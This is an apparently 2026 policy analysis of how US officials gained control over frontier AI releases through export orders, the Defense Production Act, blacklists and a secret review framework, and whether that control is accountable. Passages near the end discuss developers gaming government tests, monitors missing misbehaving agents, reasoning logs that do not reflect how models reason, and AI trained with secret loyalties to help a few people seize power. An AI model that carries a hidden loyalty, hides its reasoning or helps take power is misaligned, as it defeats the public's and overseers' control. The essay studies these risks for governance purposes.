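Anthropic didn't ask customers for their nationality. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* explains that signing up for a cloud service typically takes little more than an email address and a form, and that users can disguise their location with cheap software. Knowing each customer's location wouldn't have been enough anyway, because the order also covered a foreign engineer in San Francisco. Since Anthropic faced criminal penalties for serving the wrong person and couldn't check any customer's nationality, it had to cut off everyone.

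The rule also did not stop an American from asking the model a question and forwarding the answer abroad. If Anthropic had been able to identify foreigners, the order would have been less disruptive but easier to evade.

Officials therefore gained more power than export law formally gives them. The legal requirement covered only foreigners' access, but Anthropic's technical problem gave officials control over Americans' access too. Even after Lutnick exempted trusted partners, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees, an American hospital or power company could get Mythos 5 only if it was on the list of trusted partners.

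To get the controls lifted, Anthropic promised not only to cooperate on future models but also to look for and fix security risks and to report malicious activity to the government, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Lutnick could reimpose the controls, with no stated criteria and no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal. A letter about two models had thus given officials a role in later releases, although neither of the letter's legal grounds mentions such a role.

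A developer could prepare for the next letter restricting foreign access by checking its customers' passports. It would then lose only its foreign customers and keep its American ones. But officials can justify a less disruptive order more easily, so they might send more of them.

Commerce had narrower options. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could publish the technical features it considers worrying in a temporary control category, so every developer would know the threshold. A Biden-era rule would have created a category for model weights, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025.

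The government could also use sanctions law, under which the Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia. But Congress exempted "informational materials" from that law, and a model's answers might qualify. The Harvard essay describes this exemption as a limit that the export regulations lack. However, section 4817 bars controls on technology that the same part of the sanctions law protects, so the exemption may also limit one of Lutnick's two grounds.

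### Compelling a developer to work for the government

Export controls can stop a developer from doing something, while the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, can require a developer to act. Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, written the day after the Pentagon threatened to use the Act, distinguishes several powers within it.

Title VII, the basis of Biden's reporting rule, lets the government collect information. Title I is much stronger. Its most familiar use is to give government orders priority. If a company sells access to a model and has more orders than it can serve, the president can require it to fill the defence order first. Agencies regularly use this power for other goods, including software.

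Title I also lets the president make companies accept contracts, and lets him allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary for national defence. During the Korean War, officials used the allocation power to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories. They have barely used it since, so its limits are largely untested.

In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, government lawyers could have argued that Claude without its contractual bans was the same product on different terms. Anthropic could have replied that the bans were part of the product and that it did not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power slightly favoured the government. An order to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks would have been harder to defend, because a retrained model looks more like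 a new product. In a similar dispute in 2016, a magistrate judge refused to make Apple help unlock an iPhone, though the government relied on a weaker statute in that case.

This is the only power in the table that could plausibly let officials direct an AGI's work. The president might order a company to assign 40,000 of its AI agents to repairing the power grid, ahead of its own research. But by default, the regulations let a company reject an order for "a service not performed", so a developer that used its AGI only internally could argue that it doesn't supply the service. Commerce can override the default, and officials could also try to allocate the data centre instead of the AI. No court has settled whether either approach would work.

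The Act no longer allows the government to take the company's property. Congress let the requisition power lapse in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. In August 2026, the Congressional Research Service explained in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* that most of the remaining powers were due to expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed them. The Act has lapsed before, including for part of autumn 2025, so officials can't be sure it will be in force in an emergency.

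### Contracts, blacklists and secrecy

Officials need no special power to set terms in a contract. An agency can refuse to buy a model unless the developer allows "any lawful use", as the Pentagon did. By the time the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, other leading developers had reportedly accepted its terms for unclassified work, and xAI for classified work too. A contract could also cover security, staffing or the developer's internal use of a model. The fictional committee in *AI 2027* gets its authority through a contract. But a developer can decline the contract, and this is easier if it has more business elsewhere.

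A developer that declines a government request can lose business through a supply-chain designation, because contractors then have to keep its product out of their work for the department. The designation doesn't give officials authority over a release or a right to see a model. Lawfare argued that the original designation of Anthropic exceeded the statute and rested on findings that didn't hold up, but the D.C. Circuit's September ruling makes the threat credible against other developers too. With AGI, however, a designation would bar the government from using the system it most wanted.

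Under current rules, an agency can normally classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, which excludes most of what a private AI company discovers. The main exception is information about the design of nuclear weapons, which is secret under the Atomic Energy Act from the moment someone thinks of it, even in a private laboratory.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Alex Mark and Scher (2025) examine whether Congress could treat dangerous AI research in the same way. They expect courts to see it as a classic prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs. The government would have to show that publication threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm. A formula that let anyone build a dangerous system at home might meet that test, but a general worry about AI progress probably wouldn't.

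Secrecy already gives officials an advantage in testing. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that the threshold for a covered frontier model is classified, so a developer may not know in advance whether its model meets it. If officials say that a classified test showed something alarming, the company might be unable to publish the result or ask outside experts to check it.

### What a court could stop

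Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear words from Congress before an agency can claim vast economic or political authority. The Supreme Court recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. A judge might similarly doubt that Congress meant a 2018 export law to let the Commerce Department withdraw a product from hundreds of millions of people. The doctrine would help a developer less against a priority order under the Defense Production Act, because Congress plainly authorised such orders.

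The First Amendment is harder to apply. In the 1990s a cryptographer named Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to publish an encryption program. A district court agreed that the rule restrained his speech, but the case ended without a binding precedent. Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They also expect courts to accept a licensing system for AI models if it has proper procedures. The June letter had almost no procedures, so it might be more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than the compulsory licensing statute that the White House says it doesn't want.

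Companies are also entitled to due process, which usually means notice and a chance to respond. Anthropic won on this point against the Pentagon in California, and it could make a similar complaint about the 90 minutes it had in June. However, courts often let officials act first in an emergency and hold the hearing later.

Getting any of these arguments before a judge is difficult. Most federal agencies must follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge a decision as arbitrary. In section 4821 of the U.S. Code, Congress exempted export controls from the Act's rules on rulemaking and judicial review. An older export law had the same exemption, and ACUS, a federal agency that studies administrative procedure, concluded that licensing decisions under that law were "final and unreviewable". The National Academies, however, found that general legal principles might allow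 some review under the older law, and that companies could contest penalties more easily than administrative decisions.

A developer could therefore argue that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the statute or violated the Constitution, but probably not that it had made a bad decision. The surest way to get a hearing would be to disobey and contest the penalty, but few boards would do that because, according to the Miami Herald, the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

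### Why developers settle

Anthropic sued over the supply-chain designation but negotiated over the export letter. Time was probably a major reason. In the earlier supply-chain case, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures 17 days after Anthropic sued, which is fast for a court. The export controls lasted 18 days, so even an equally quick victory would have restored Fable at about the same time as negotiation did, and it would have left Anthropic with a worse relationship with the government.

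Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, at a valuation above $900 billion. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), the ban and uncertainty about regulation were likely to put off some investors. A lawsuit would have prolonged that uncertainty, and a victory would have protected competitors that had paid none of the costs.

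The only known challenge to the order came from Legion LegalTech, a customer that had built its product on Fable. It sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the export statute and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion dropped the case after the government lifted the controls. As a result, no court ruled on whether access to a model is an export.

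Governments can end such cases deliberately. In 2007, while an appeal was pending, the State Department dropped its policy of refusing export licences to one company. The D.C. Circuit dismissed the appeal as moot and vacated the lower court's judgment. If officials withdraw an order whenever a ruling gets close, its legality stays uncertain and they can issue it again.

### How a voluntary scheme can compel

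A company deciding whether to join the voluntary review has to consider the risk of staying out. Suppose a 30-day delay would cost a developer $100 million, and an order withdrawing the model after launch would cost it $1 billion. The developer should accept the delay if it thinks staying out carries more than a 10% chance of such an order. Even an unlawful order could create this pressure, provided no court would block it within days. Vague criteria also help officials, because a developer that doesn't know what triggers an order can't easily conclude that the chance is below 10%.

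Officials have come close to making the threat openly. When a congressman asked in July whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". James Baker, a former military appeals judge quoted by Rozenshtein, has observed that potential legal authority can give the government enough leverage without anyone invoking it. Spencer Fane calls the voluntary framework "coercive in practice". The firm represented Legion, so it isn't neutral, but Kessler's answer supports its conclusion.

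Companies could also face pressure to participate without any threat from officials, according to Ropes & Gray. Once most large developers take part, customers, insurers and investors may start to treat participation as ordinary care. A company that stays out would then have to explain its decision to them.

Still, a developer may cooperate for reasons other than a threat. Just Security argues that the leading companies benefit from the scheme because they help choose the trusted partners and gain the government's protection against smaller competitors. OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the June order, and one of the company's executives said it would press for mandatory evaluations. OpenAI might have joined the review without being threatened, though a developer that opposed the review would not have.

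A statutory requirement would apply whether or not officials were angry with a company, while an informal threat depends on their willingness to act on it. If the White House ignored a few refusals, developers would see less risk in refusing, and some would stop cooperating.

### The case for acting first

Supporters of emergency powers think officials can't wait for Congress when a model might help someone attack a hospital that night. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* supports the reading that the June order was the export system working as designed, with Commerce stopping the possible harm first and leaving the technical argument for later.

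History partly supports this argument. Congress created the Federal Aviation Administration after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and passed its main banking reforms after the 2008 financial crisis. Mark and Scher warn that responding to a dangerous AI system after the fact may be too late, and that even an agency with new powers might write rules too slowly to keep up. If an AGI could speed up research as much as some forecasters expect, a year of public comment would take too long to be useful.

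But a power to act quickly can still have limits. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that officials produce a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before suspending a widely used model, send it to Congress within 48 hours, and let the order expire after 30 days unless new evidence justifies renewing it. The Fable order ended in less than 30 days, so the time limit wouldn't have shortened it. The written finding might have, because Anthropic could have answered it immediately with its tests of weaker models.

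## How developers respond, and whether they will keep giving early access

OpenAI and Anthropic complied when the government restricted their new models in June 2026, but both said publicly that they wanted a different system. Neither asked officials to stay out of releases altogether. OpenAI objected mainly to officials choosing its customers, and Anthropic to officials acting without published rules.

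### What the companies asked for

OpenAI called the limited preview of GPT-5.6 a short-term step and said it didn't believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". It complained that the restriction kept the best tools from cyber defenders and foreign partners, among others. It agreed to the preview because it thought this was the surest way to a general release within weeks. Sam Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing wasn't a bad idea, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*.

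Anthropic was willing to give officials more formal power than the White House says it wants. On 12 June, as it shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". But it objected to the standard officials had just applied, arguing that every safeguard in the industry has some narrow jailbreak, so recalling models over one would stop nearly all releases. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to prefer a law, because it would bind competitors too.

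The two companies also disagree about state laws. OpenAI wants a federal standard to replace them, while Anthropic opposes that unless the federal law is at least as strong, according to 高's (2026) report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. Google has proposed an industry-backed body, under federal supervision, to check voluntary safety audits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have campaigned against early restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

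Those three sent people to the White House meeting on the framework in August, but most smaller developers were not represented. Nolan reports that the framework seems to cover only closed models, and that open-weight developers were unsure whether they could submit theirs. Developers left out of the framework avoid a wait of up to 30 days, but some worry that customers will prefer "government-approved" models, as a bank choosing between two AI systems might well do. In a September letter, more than 25 organisations asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy entrenched the biggest companies (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). Two advocacy groups led the letter, so it is only indirect evidence of what small developers want.

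### What Anthropic promised in June

On 30 June, when the Commerce Department lifted its controls, Anthropic published four commitments:

1. It will give designated government partners expanded early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. The partners will also get the safeguards, and Anthropic's technical staff will work alongside the testers.
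2. It will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let officials test the repairs. It will also share its threat reports before publication and join the government's clearinghouse for software flaws.
3. It will set up teams for joint security research and supply computing power for government tests.
4. It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

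Joint research and computing power don't appear among the promises listed in Lutnick's letter, so Anthropic may have offered more than officials required.

The commitment on early access applies before a "broad release", so it doesn't cover any model that Anthropic keeps for itself. It wouldn't clearly cover Model 2, which Anthropic's staff were using heavily by August.

Anthropic also started drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says the technique that Amazon reported would score very low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same things. If officials adopted such a scale, a developer could predict which findings would lead to an order, which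 it could not do in June.

### What gives each side bargaining strength

The government needed the models it had restricted. Before the shutdown, Mythos had found 23,019 software issues, including 6,202 of high or critical severity, according to InfoQ (2026). David Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and that Fable would return to general release "as soon as possible". Fortune (2026) reported that the trusted partners who first regained access to Mythos 5 were cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Spencer Fane noted that more than 80 cybersecurity executives also supported Anthropic, signing an open letter that called the threat overstated.

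But officials needed a capability more than a particular company. In mid-June, about three months after blacklisting Anthropic, the Department of War said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off the company's models, according to Fortune (2026). Moving the rest took until October. Officials could not switch like this if they relied on an AGI that had no substitute.

About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, and about 47% of its sales went through distributors such as Amazon and Google, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). An export order threatens the foreign revenue directly, and a distributor that fears trouble with the US government could threaten much of the rest.

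The June order also shut Anthropic's foreign employees out of the two models. The government approved 219 people for H-1B skilled-worker visas at Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas*, which cited Newsweek. The figure doesn't show how many still work there, and other foreign staff may hold different visas. Anthropic warned investors about "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel", though the administration isn't known to have taken any.

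In its prospectus, the company also mentioned the June controls and said similar actions could recur, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies routinely list unlikely dangers in a prospectus, so we can't tell from the warning how likely Anthropic thought another order was. But the warning does mean that every future dispute with officials also concerns shareholders.

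When Washington uses its power over foreign access, it risks pushing other countries toward AI from elsewhere. Sobhan reported that some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI. RANE, a risk intelligence company, warned that limits on American models could hand foreign sales to Chinese competitors. According to Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, Anthropic similarly told investors that tighter Western rules might let companies in less regulated places grow faster.

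This argument is strong as long as Chinese models are nearly as good as American ones. A hospital in Brazil that can't get GPT-5.6 can download a Chinese open-weight model instead. If one American company had an AGI and nobody else did, the hospital would have no equivalent to download. Officials would also have a stronger reason to keep the system away from foreigners, so the developer would need a different argument.

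Large developers may also accept more government involvement than their bargaining strength suggests, because review can protect them from smaller competitors. A month's delay might put a startup out of business if it has to show investors a product, but it is only a nuisance to a company with billions in revenue. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that give them a "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). OpenAI's objection to the government picking customers suggests that this protection has limits even for the biggest firms.

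### How a developer could show less

OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 might discourage the next developer from giving early access. After a month of previews, the company faced tighter limits than it had expected. Even after OpenAI shared its plan for the limited release, Lutnick called Altman and warned him against going ahead without approval from more agencies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*.

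Anthropic reportedly worked with officials before launching Fable and heard no objection, though Lawfare cites an official who said the administration asked for a delay and Anthropic declined. If the company's version is right, an executive might conclude that early access gives officials more time to object but doesn't protect the developer from a later order.

A developer that reached this conclusion could show officials the model later without lying. The voluntary framework allows government access for up to 30 days, so giving ten days would comply. Nolan reports that officials asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible, so they are partly responsible for getting access late. By the time a model is that close to launch, a company may have used it internally for months.

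The reported security rules could encourage further delay. During a review, the framework would keep the model in a high-security environment and limit employees' access to it. Nolan took these limits to cover the developer's own staff. If Nolan is right, a company using an AGI for research would lose its best research tool for up to a month by submitting it, and might wait as long as it could before doing so.

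A developer could also share less. In its safety framework, xAI said it "may" give government agencies unredacted information "as necessities dictate". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company only 25% for information sharing, partly because of such wording. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares AI companies with banks, which tend to game regulators' stress tests. For example, a developer might give testers a model that can run for only a minute on each problem, while its own staff can run it for a day.

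The hardest response to detect would be for developers to avoid learning things they would have to report. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that pressure to publish details of internal governance may discourage companies from examining their own practices closely. Developers could likewise avoid testing for dangerous abilities, because they would then have no results to report.

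Even companies that look for problems miss some. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of the samples in the runs behind two reported cases of misbehaving agents, and Anthropic's first scan for such incidents missed one of four. These gaps may well be unintentional, but they would make deliberate neglect hard to prove.

### When concealment costs less

A developer's temptation to conceal a model's abilities depends on what it expects to lose by disclosing or concealing them. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has a model with alarming abilities. If it discloses them, there is a 50% chance that officials will make a demand that costs the company $30 million. If it conceals them and officials find out, it loses $80 million through penalties, lost trust and harsher controls.

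Disclosure has an expected cost of 0.5 × $30 million, or $15 million. If the probability of discovery is p, concealment has an expected cost of p × $80 million. Disclosure is therefore cheaper when p exceeds 15/80, or 18.75%. If p were 10%, concealment would have an expected cost of $8 million, and a company that cared only about money would choose it.

| What changes | Expected cost of disclosure ($ million) | Cost if officials discover concealment ($ million) | Disclosure is cheaper if the chance of discovery exceeds |
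|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 15 | 80 | 19% |
| Officials make a demand 90% of the time | 27 | 80 | 34% |
| The demand costs 200 | 100 | 80 | No chance is high enough |
| Testing is worth 5 to the developer | 10 | 80 | 13% |
| A law doubles the cost of discovery | 15 | 160 | 9% |
| Officials make a demand 20% of the time | 6 | 80 | 8% |

For a model that the company plans to sell, the chance of discovery is far above 19%, because customers and researchers will soon learn what it can do. Concealment would delay discovery by a few weeks at most. Internal models are easier to conceal. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that a company could run a highly capable internal system for years, and that regulators could not detect it unless someone blew the whistle or the company released it.

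Large companies leak, as Anthropic and OpenAI employees showed in November, but a leak would be less likely if only a few trusted people had access to an AGI. The models that officials would most need to see early might therefore be the least likely to be discovered.

A demand involving these models might also cost developers the most. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company will lose to competitors if that plan fails. A demand to slow that work could cost far more than having fewer customers. If a company expects disclosure to cost more than getting caught, as in the $200 million example, it would save money by concealing even if it were certain to get caught. Penalties adequate for today's releases might then be much too small.

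The calculation also exaggerates the temptation because it counts every later demand as a result of disclosure. Officials can learn about a model from other companies, as they did from Amazon, or from the news. Suppose they would make the same demand 30% of the time even if the developer disclosed nothing. Disclosure then raises the probability of a demand by only 20 percentage points, which adds $6 million in expected cost, and disclosing is worthwhile once the chance of discovery exceeds 7.5%. So if early access isn't the main cause of officials' demands, as the comparison cases suggest, developers have less reason to restrict it.

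Developers may also have their own reasons to give some people early access to a model. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) simulates a contest between an AI company, an attacker and a defender. The defender has to build and test a fix before using it, while the attacker only has to exploit the flaw, so giving both the same AI model at the same time helps the attacker more. Giving defenders early access was the best choice for the company itself in 80–95% of simulated cases.

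The estimates behind those cases came from language models acting as a panel of experts, so the percentages should be treated with caution. The model also doesn't include a government official who might block the release after seeing the system. It explains programmes that developers run themselves, such as Glasswing, better than it explains their willingness to show systems to the White House.

### Changing the incentives

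Mandatory reporting would give developers more to lose from concealment and could make discovery more likely. California already requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to *Deviant Machines*. New York requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model there. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers serious incidents throughout a model's life, even if the company never releases the model.

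Incident reports are a poor substitute for early access because they arrive after something has gone wrong. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for mandatory reports on models' abilities and developers' hardware stockpiles, and for whistleblower protection. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that companies will never voluntarily report near-misses that might damage their reputations, and recommends data-breach reporting laws as a template. Requiring all developers to report would also remove one disadvantage of honesty, since a developer that reported a dangerous ability would know its competitors had to do the same.

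But regulators may have no power to ask about a model's abilities until they show that a reporting law applies to it, and they may need to know those abilities to show that. A duty to report only known dangers would also give companies a reason not to look for others. The law would therefore have to require certain tests as well, which is difficult because researchers can't reliably translate test scores into levels of risk, as *The Closing Window* concedes.

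Another remedy is to limit what officials may do with the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes safe harbours, which reduce or waive penalties for companies that find a violation through an audit, disclose it promptly and fix it. The protection can exclude serious cases and bad faith. A similar rule for early access might stop officials from blocking a release over a test result unless the danger passed a published threshold. Officials would then be less likely to demand a role in decisions about AGI's use after most tests, but they could still act on the worst findings.

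Developers currently have no such assurance. After AI companies disclosed a series of break-ins by their agents, Ferguson opened an investigation into several of them, and Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. Investigating a break-in is reasonable, but a company may wonder whether its next voluntary report will become evidence against it. A promise from the White House wouldn't remove that worry, because the officials who made it could change their minds in an emergency, whereas a statute would be harder to abandon.

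Separating testers from the officials who control releases would also make disclosure safer for developers, who already seem to give the most access to people who can't give them orders. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and that Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Those evaluators can examine the work and give warnings, but they have no power to stop anything.

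Rosenbacke and colleagues see that as a weakness. They argue that the people who build AI, those who check it and those with authority to stop it are in different organisations with no structure connecting them, and they want an outside supervisor with the power to stop a system. Their objection is serious, because complete separation would protect disclosure by making it useless for control. The American government has been moving away from separation. CAISI now has its informal line to the White House, and Nolan reports that a mix of administration officials, not a single agency, will run the reviews under the August framework.

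As a compromise, testers could send ordinary findings only to the developer and pass those above an agreed threshold to officials who could act. In a related arrangement, American pilots report near-misses to NASA, which removes their names before the aviation regulator sees the reports. Removing names would do little to protect AI developers, since officials could guess which of a handful of companies had built the model. Developers would have to rely on the threshold instead, and trust testers to apply it when a senior official called to ask what they had found.

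## Whether a role for officials gives the public control

When officials gain a role in decisions about a frontier model, power moves from a company's executives to a small group in the executive branch. In 2026 that group included the NSA director, who sets the threshold for reviewing models; Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who stopped Fable 5; and staff in two White House offices, who asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. None of them were elected, but they answer to an elected president and, in different ways, to Congress and the courts. If nobody outside the group can find out what it decided, these officials may be as unaccountable to the public as the executives were.

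### The case for elected officials

The best argument for giving officials a role is that a government can make all AI companies pause at once, which is true even if officials are no wiser than executives. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, said in October 2026 that AI companies had "too much of a collective action problem" to police themselves, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. A company that pauses to fix a danger may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't, so every company may take risks that it wouldn't take if it had no competitors.

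Executives also impose risks on people who never agreed to them. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. He may have good reasons for building the technology anyway, but the public had no part in weighing them.

In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked Senate leaders to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. In a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), the coalition argued that companies hadn't been fully open about incidents with unreleased models, and that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies choose to disclose.

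Elections are a crude way to control decisions like these, though. Americans won't choose another president until November 2028, and the current one can't run again. A voter who dislikes how the White House handled GPT-5.6 has one vote to cover that, taxes, war and every other issue. Congress, courts and journalists can act between elections, but only on decisions they know about.

### Secret results and secret rules

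Some test results have to be secret. If a model can break into a common type of controller in water plants, publishing that finding would show attackers where to look before the plants had fixed the flaw. Results might also reveal what the government's own hackers can do. Even legislators who want more openness accept this. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill now before Congress, would exempt companies' submissions from freedom of information laws.

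This reasoning applies much more to findings than to procedures. For example, the law on wiretaps for foreign intelligence is public, although the warrants are secret. The White House could similarly publish who decides whether to hold back a model, how long they have to decide and how a company can object, without revealing any software flaws.

Officials' role in reviewing models had not given the public control by the autumn. The White House finished its review framework in August, but the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News, and on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The points Conner listed as unclear included which models the framework covered, who had access to the text, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. These points matter because the process could influence how companies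 develop and use advanced AI, as Tucker (2026) noted in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*.

Officials haven't disclosed the full list of trusted partners either. Membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*. A bank that isn't a member can't tell whether officials rejected it or never considered it.

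The Center for American Progress gives a more political example, in which the administration makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democratic one. Republicans would have a better system for planning their campaign strategy, and Democrats might not know. The president could also hold back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which his family had invested. These cases are hypothetical, and the Center has little trust in this president, but a Republican could make the same complaint about a Democratic White House.

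If officials published the whole list, attackers could see which utilities didn't have the best defensive tools. Officials could instead publish the criteria and the number of partners of each kind, and give the names to Congress. That would probably be enough to expose favouritism towards a political party.

There is also no clear right of appeal. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic offered none, and export law gives courts little scope to review such orders. An organisation that wants to be a trusted partner is in an even weaker position, because it has no published criteria to cite if it complains to the officials who left it out.

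Congress has had trouble getting answers too. On 4 August five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about what Warner's office called "opaque standards" for judging a model's risk to national security (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Warner was vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, whose members regularly hear classified information, so secrecy alone can't explain why he had to ask by letter. The senators wanted a statutory process that was "public, durable, and technically grounded" (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

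### Which part of the government gets access

A government contains many potential users of AGI, as the economist Tyler Cowen pointed out in *AGI and the division of powers within government*, published on Marginal Revolution when GPT-4 was the current model. He imagined an AI that could judge policies better than human analysts, devise the best campaign strategies and write better Supreme Court opinions. Few questions about political advantage would arise if everyone could use it, but if cost or national security limited access, someone would have to decide who in government could use it.

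Cowen asked whether any member of the House of Representatives could consult the system, and whether incumbents would then have a large advantage over challengers. He asked whether the president could veto other people's access, and whether a rival presidential candidate would have any. He also asked whether the security agencies could shut out elected politicians, which might make the agencies and the executive branch much more powerful. He saw similar problems with governors, the Federal Reserve and Britain's opposition parties. A small party in a coalition might demand equal access, which would give coalitions more to fight over and more people who could leak.

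He offered no answers, and existing customs provide only partial ones. Sitting presidents have traditionally offered intelligence briefings to the opposing party's presidential candidates, but as a courtesy. A briefing is also much less useful than a system that can answer further questions.

Suppose the White House has an AGI and Congress doesn't. The president's staff use it overnight to draft a budget, write a legal defence of each cut and predict how every senator will respond. A Senate committee has a dozen people and three weeks to reply. Congress can still reject the budget, but it may no longer understand it well enough to know what to reject. In Aghion and Tirole's model, Congress keeps its formal authority but loses much of its real authority. Giving early access only to executive agencies would give them this kind of advantage, though a month's head start matters less if everyone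 else gets the system afterwards.

Giving all 535 members of Congress and their staff the same access would create a serious security problem, as Cowen saw. Access for a few committees, in secure rooms and with their own technical staff, would be more practical. The committees would need members from both parties, or the majority party would get the advantage the arrangement was supposed to prevent.

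### The double black box

Legislators can have access to AI without knowing how agencies are using it. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls this problem the "double black box", also the title of her 2025 book. AI systems are one black box, because even their developers often can't explain why a system produced a particular answer. National security agencies are the other, because they work in secret.

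For example, an intelligence agency might use a model to choose 200 people for surveillance. In an ordinary secret programme, a congressional committee could call the analysts to a closed hearing and ask how they chose. If the model made the choice, the analysts might not know. Outside researchers could help explain the model's behaviour, but the agency would refuse them access because its data are classified.

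Deeks has suggested that Congress regulate the riskiest uses of AI somewhat as it regulates covert action, which requires the president's written approval and a report to the intelligence committees. The president couldn't claim ignorance of those uses, and at least a few legislators would know about them. But covert operations are fairly rare, whereas an agency might use AI for thousands of decisions an hour, so the president could approve only whole categories of use.

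Developers can't do much of this checking themselves. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that government contracts often forbid companies from keeping any data. Anthropic also couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude. Forethought proposes requiring agencies to log their use of AI, treat the logs as federal records and automatically send suspicious cases to an oversight body. It also proposes giving Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), more capacity to examine secret uses.

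AI may be easier to audit than people in one respect, because a log can record every instruction and answer. A general who gives an unlawful order by telephone may leave no record. But a log of a model's reasoning helps only if it shows how the model actually reasoned, and reportedly it doesn't always do so for the most advanced unreleased models.

### How exclusive access could lead to a seizure of power

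Officials could secretly use AI for something far more serious than misplaced surveillance. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a few officials or executives, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over an established democracy.

One argument is that rulers are held in check by their need for other people's cooperation. A president who wants to dissolve the legislature needs soldiers to surround it and officials to keep governing, and many of them may refuse. In South Korea's constitutional crisis of 2024, for example, several military commanders refused orders. AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove this check.

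Davidson and his co-authors are concerned with systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. They describe three ways in which such systems could make a coup easier:

- Leaders could openly build a workforce of AI systems that obeyed them above anyone else. A president might argue that military robots should follow the commander-in-chief, and nobody might specify what the robots should do if an order was illegal.
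- Someone could give a system a secret loyalty. A chief executive might have obedient AI researchers train the next model to serve the executive while appearing to serve everyone. That model could pass the loyalty on to its successors, until one of them ran part of the army.
- A few people could keep the most powerful abilities to themselves. They might use these to hack other people's weapons, build their own or plan a political takeover.

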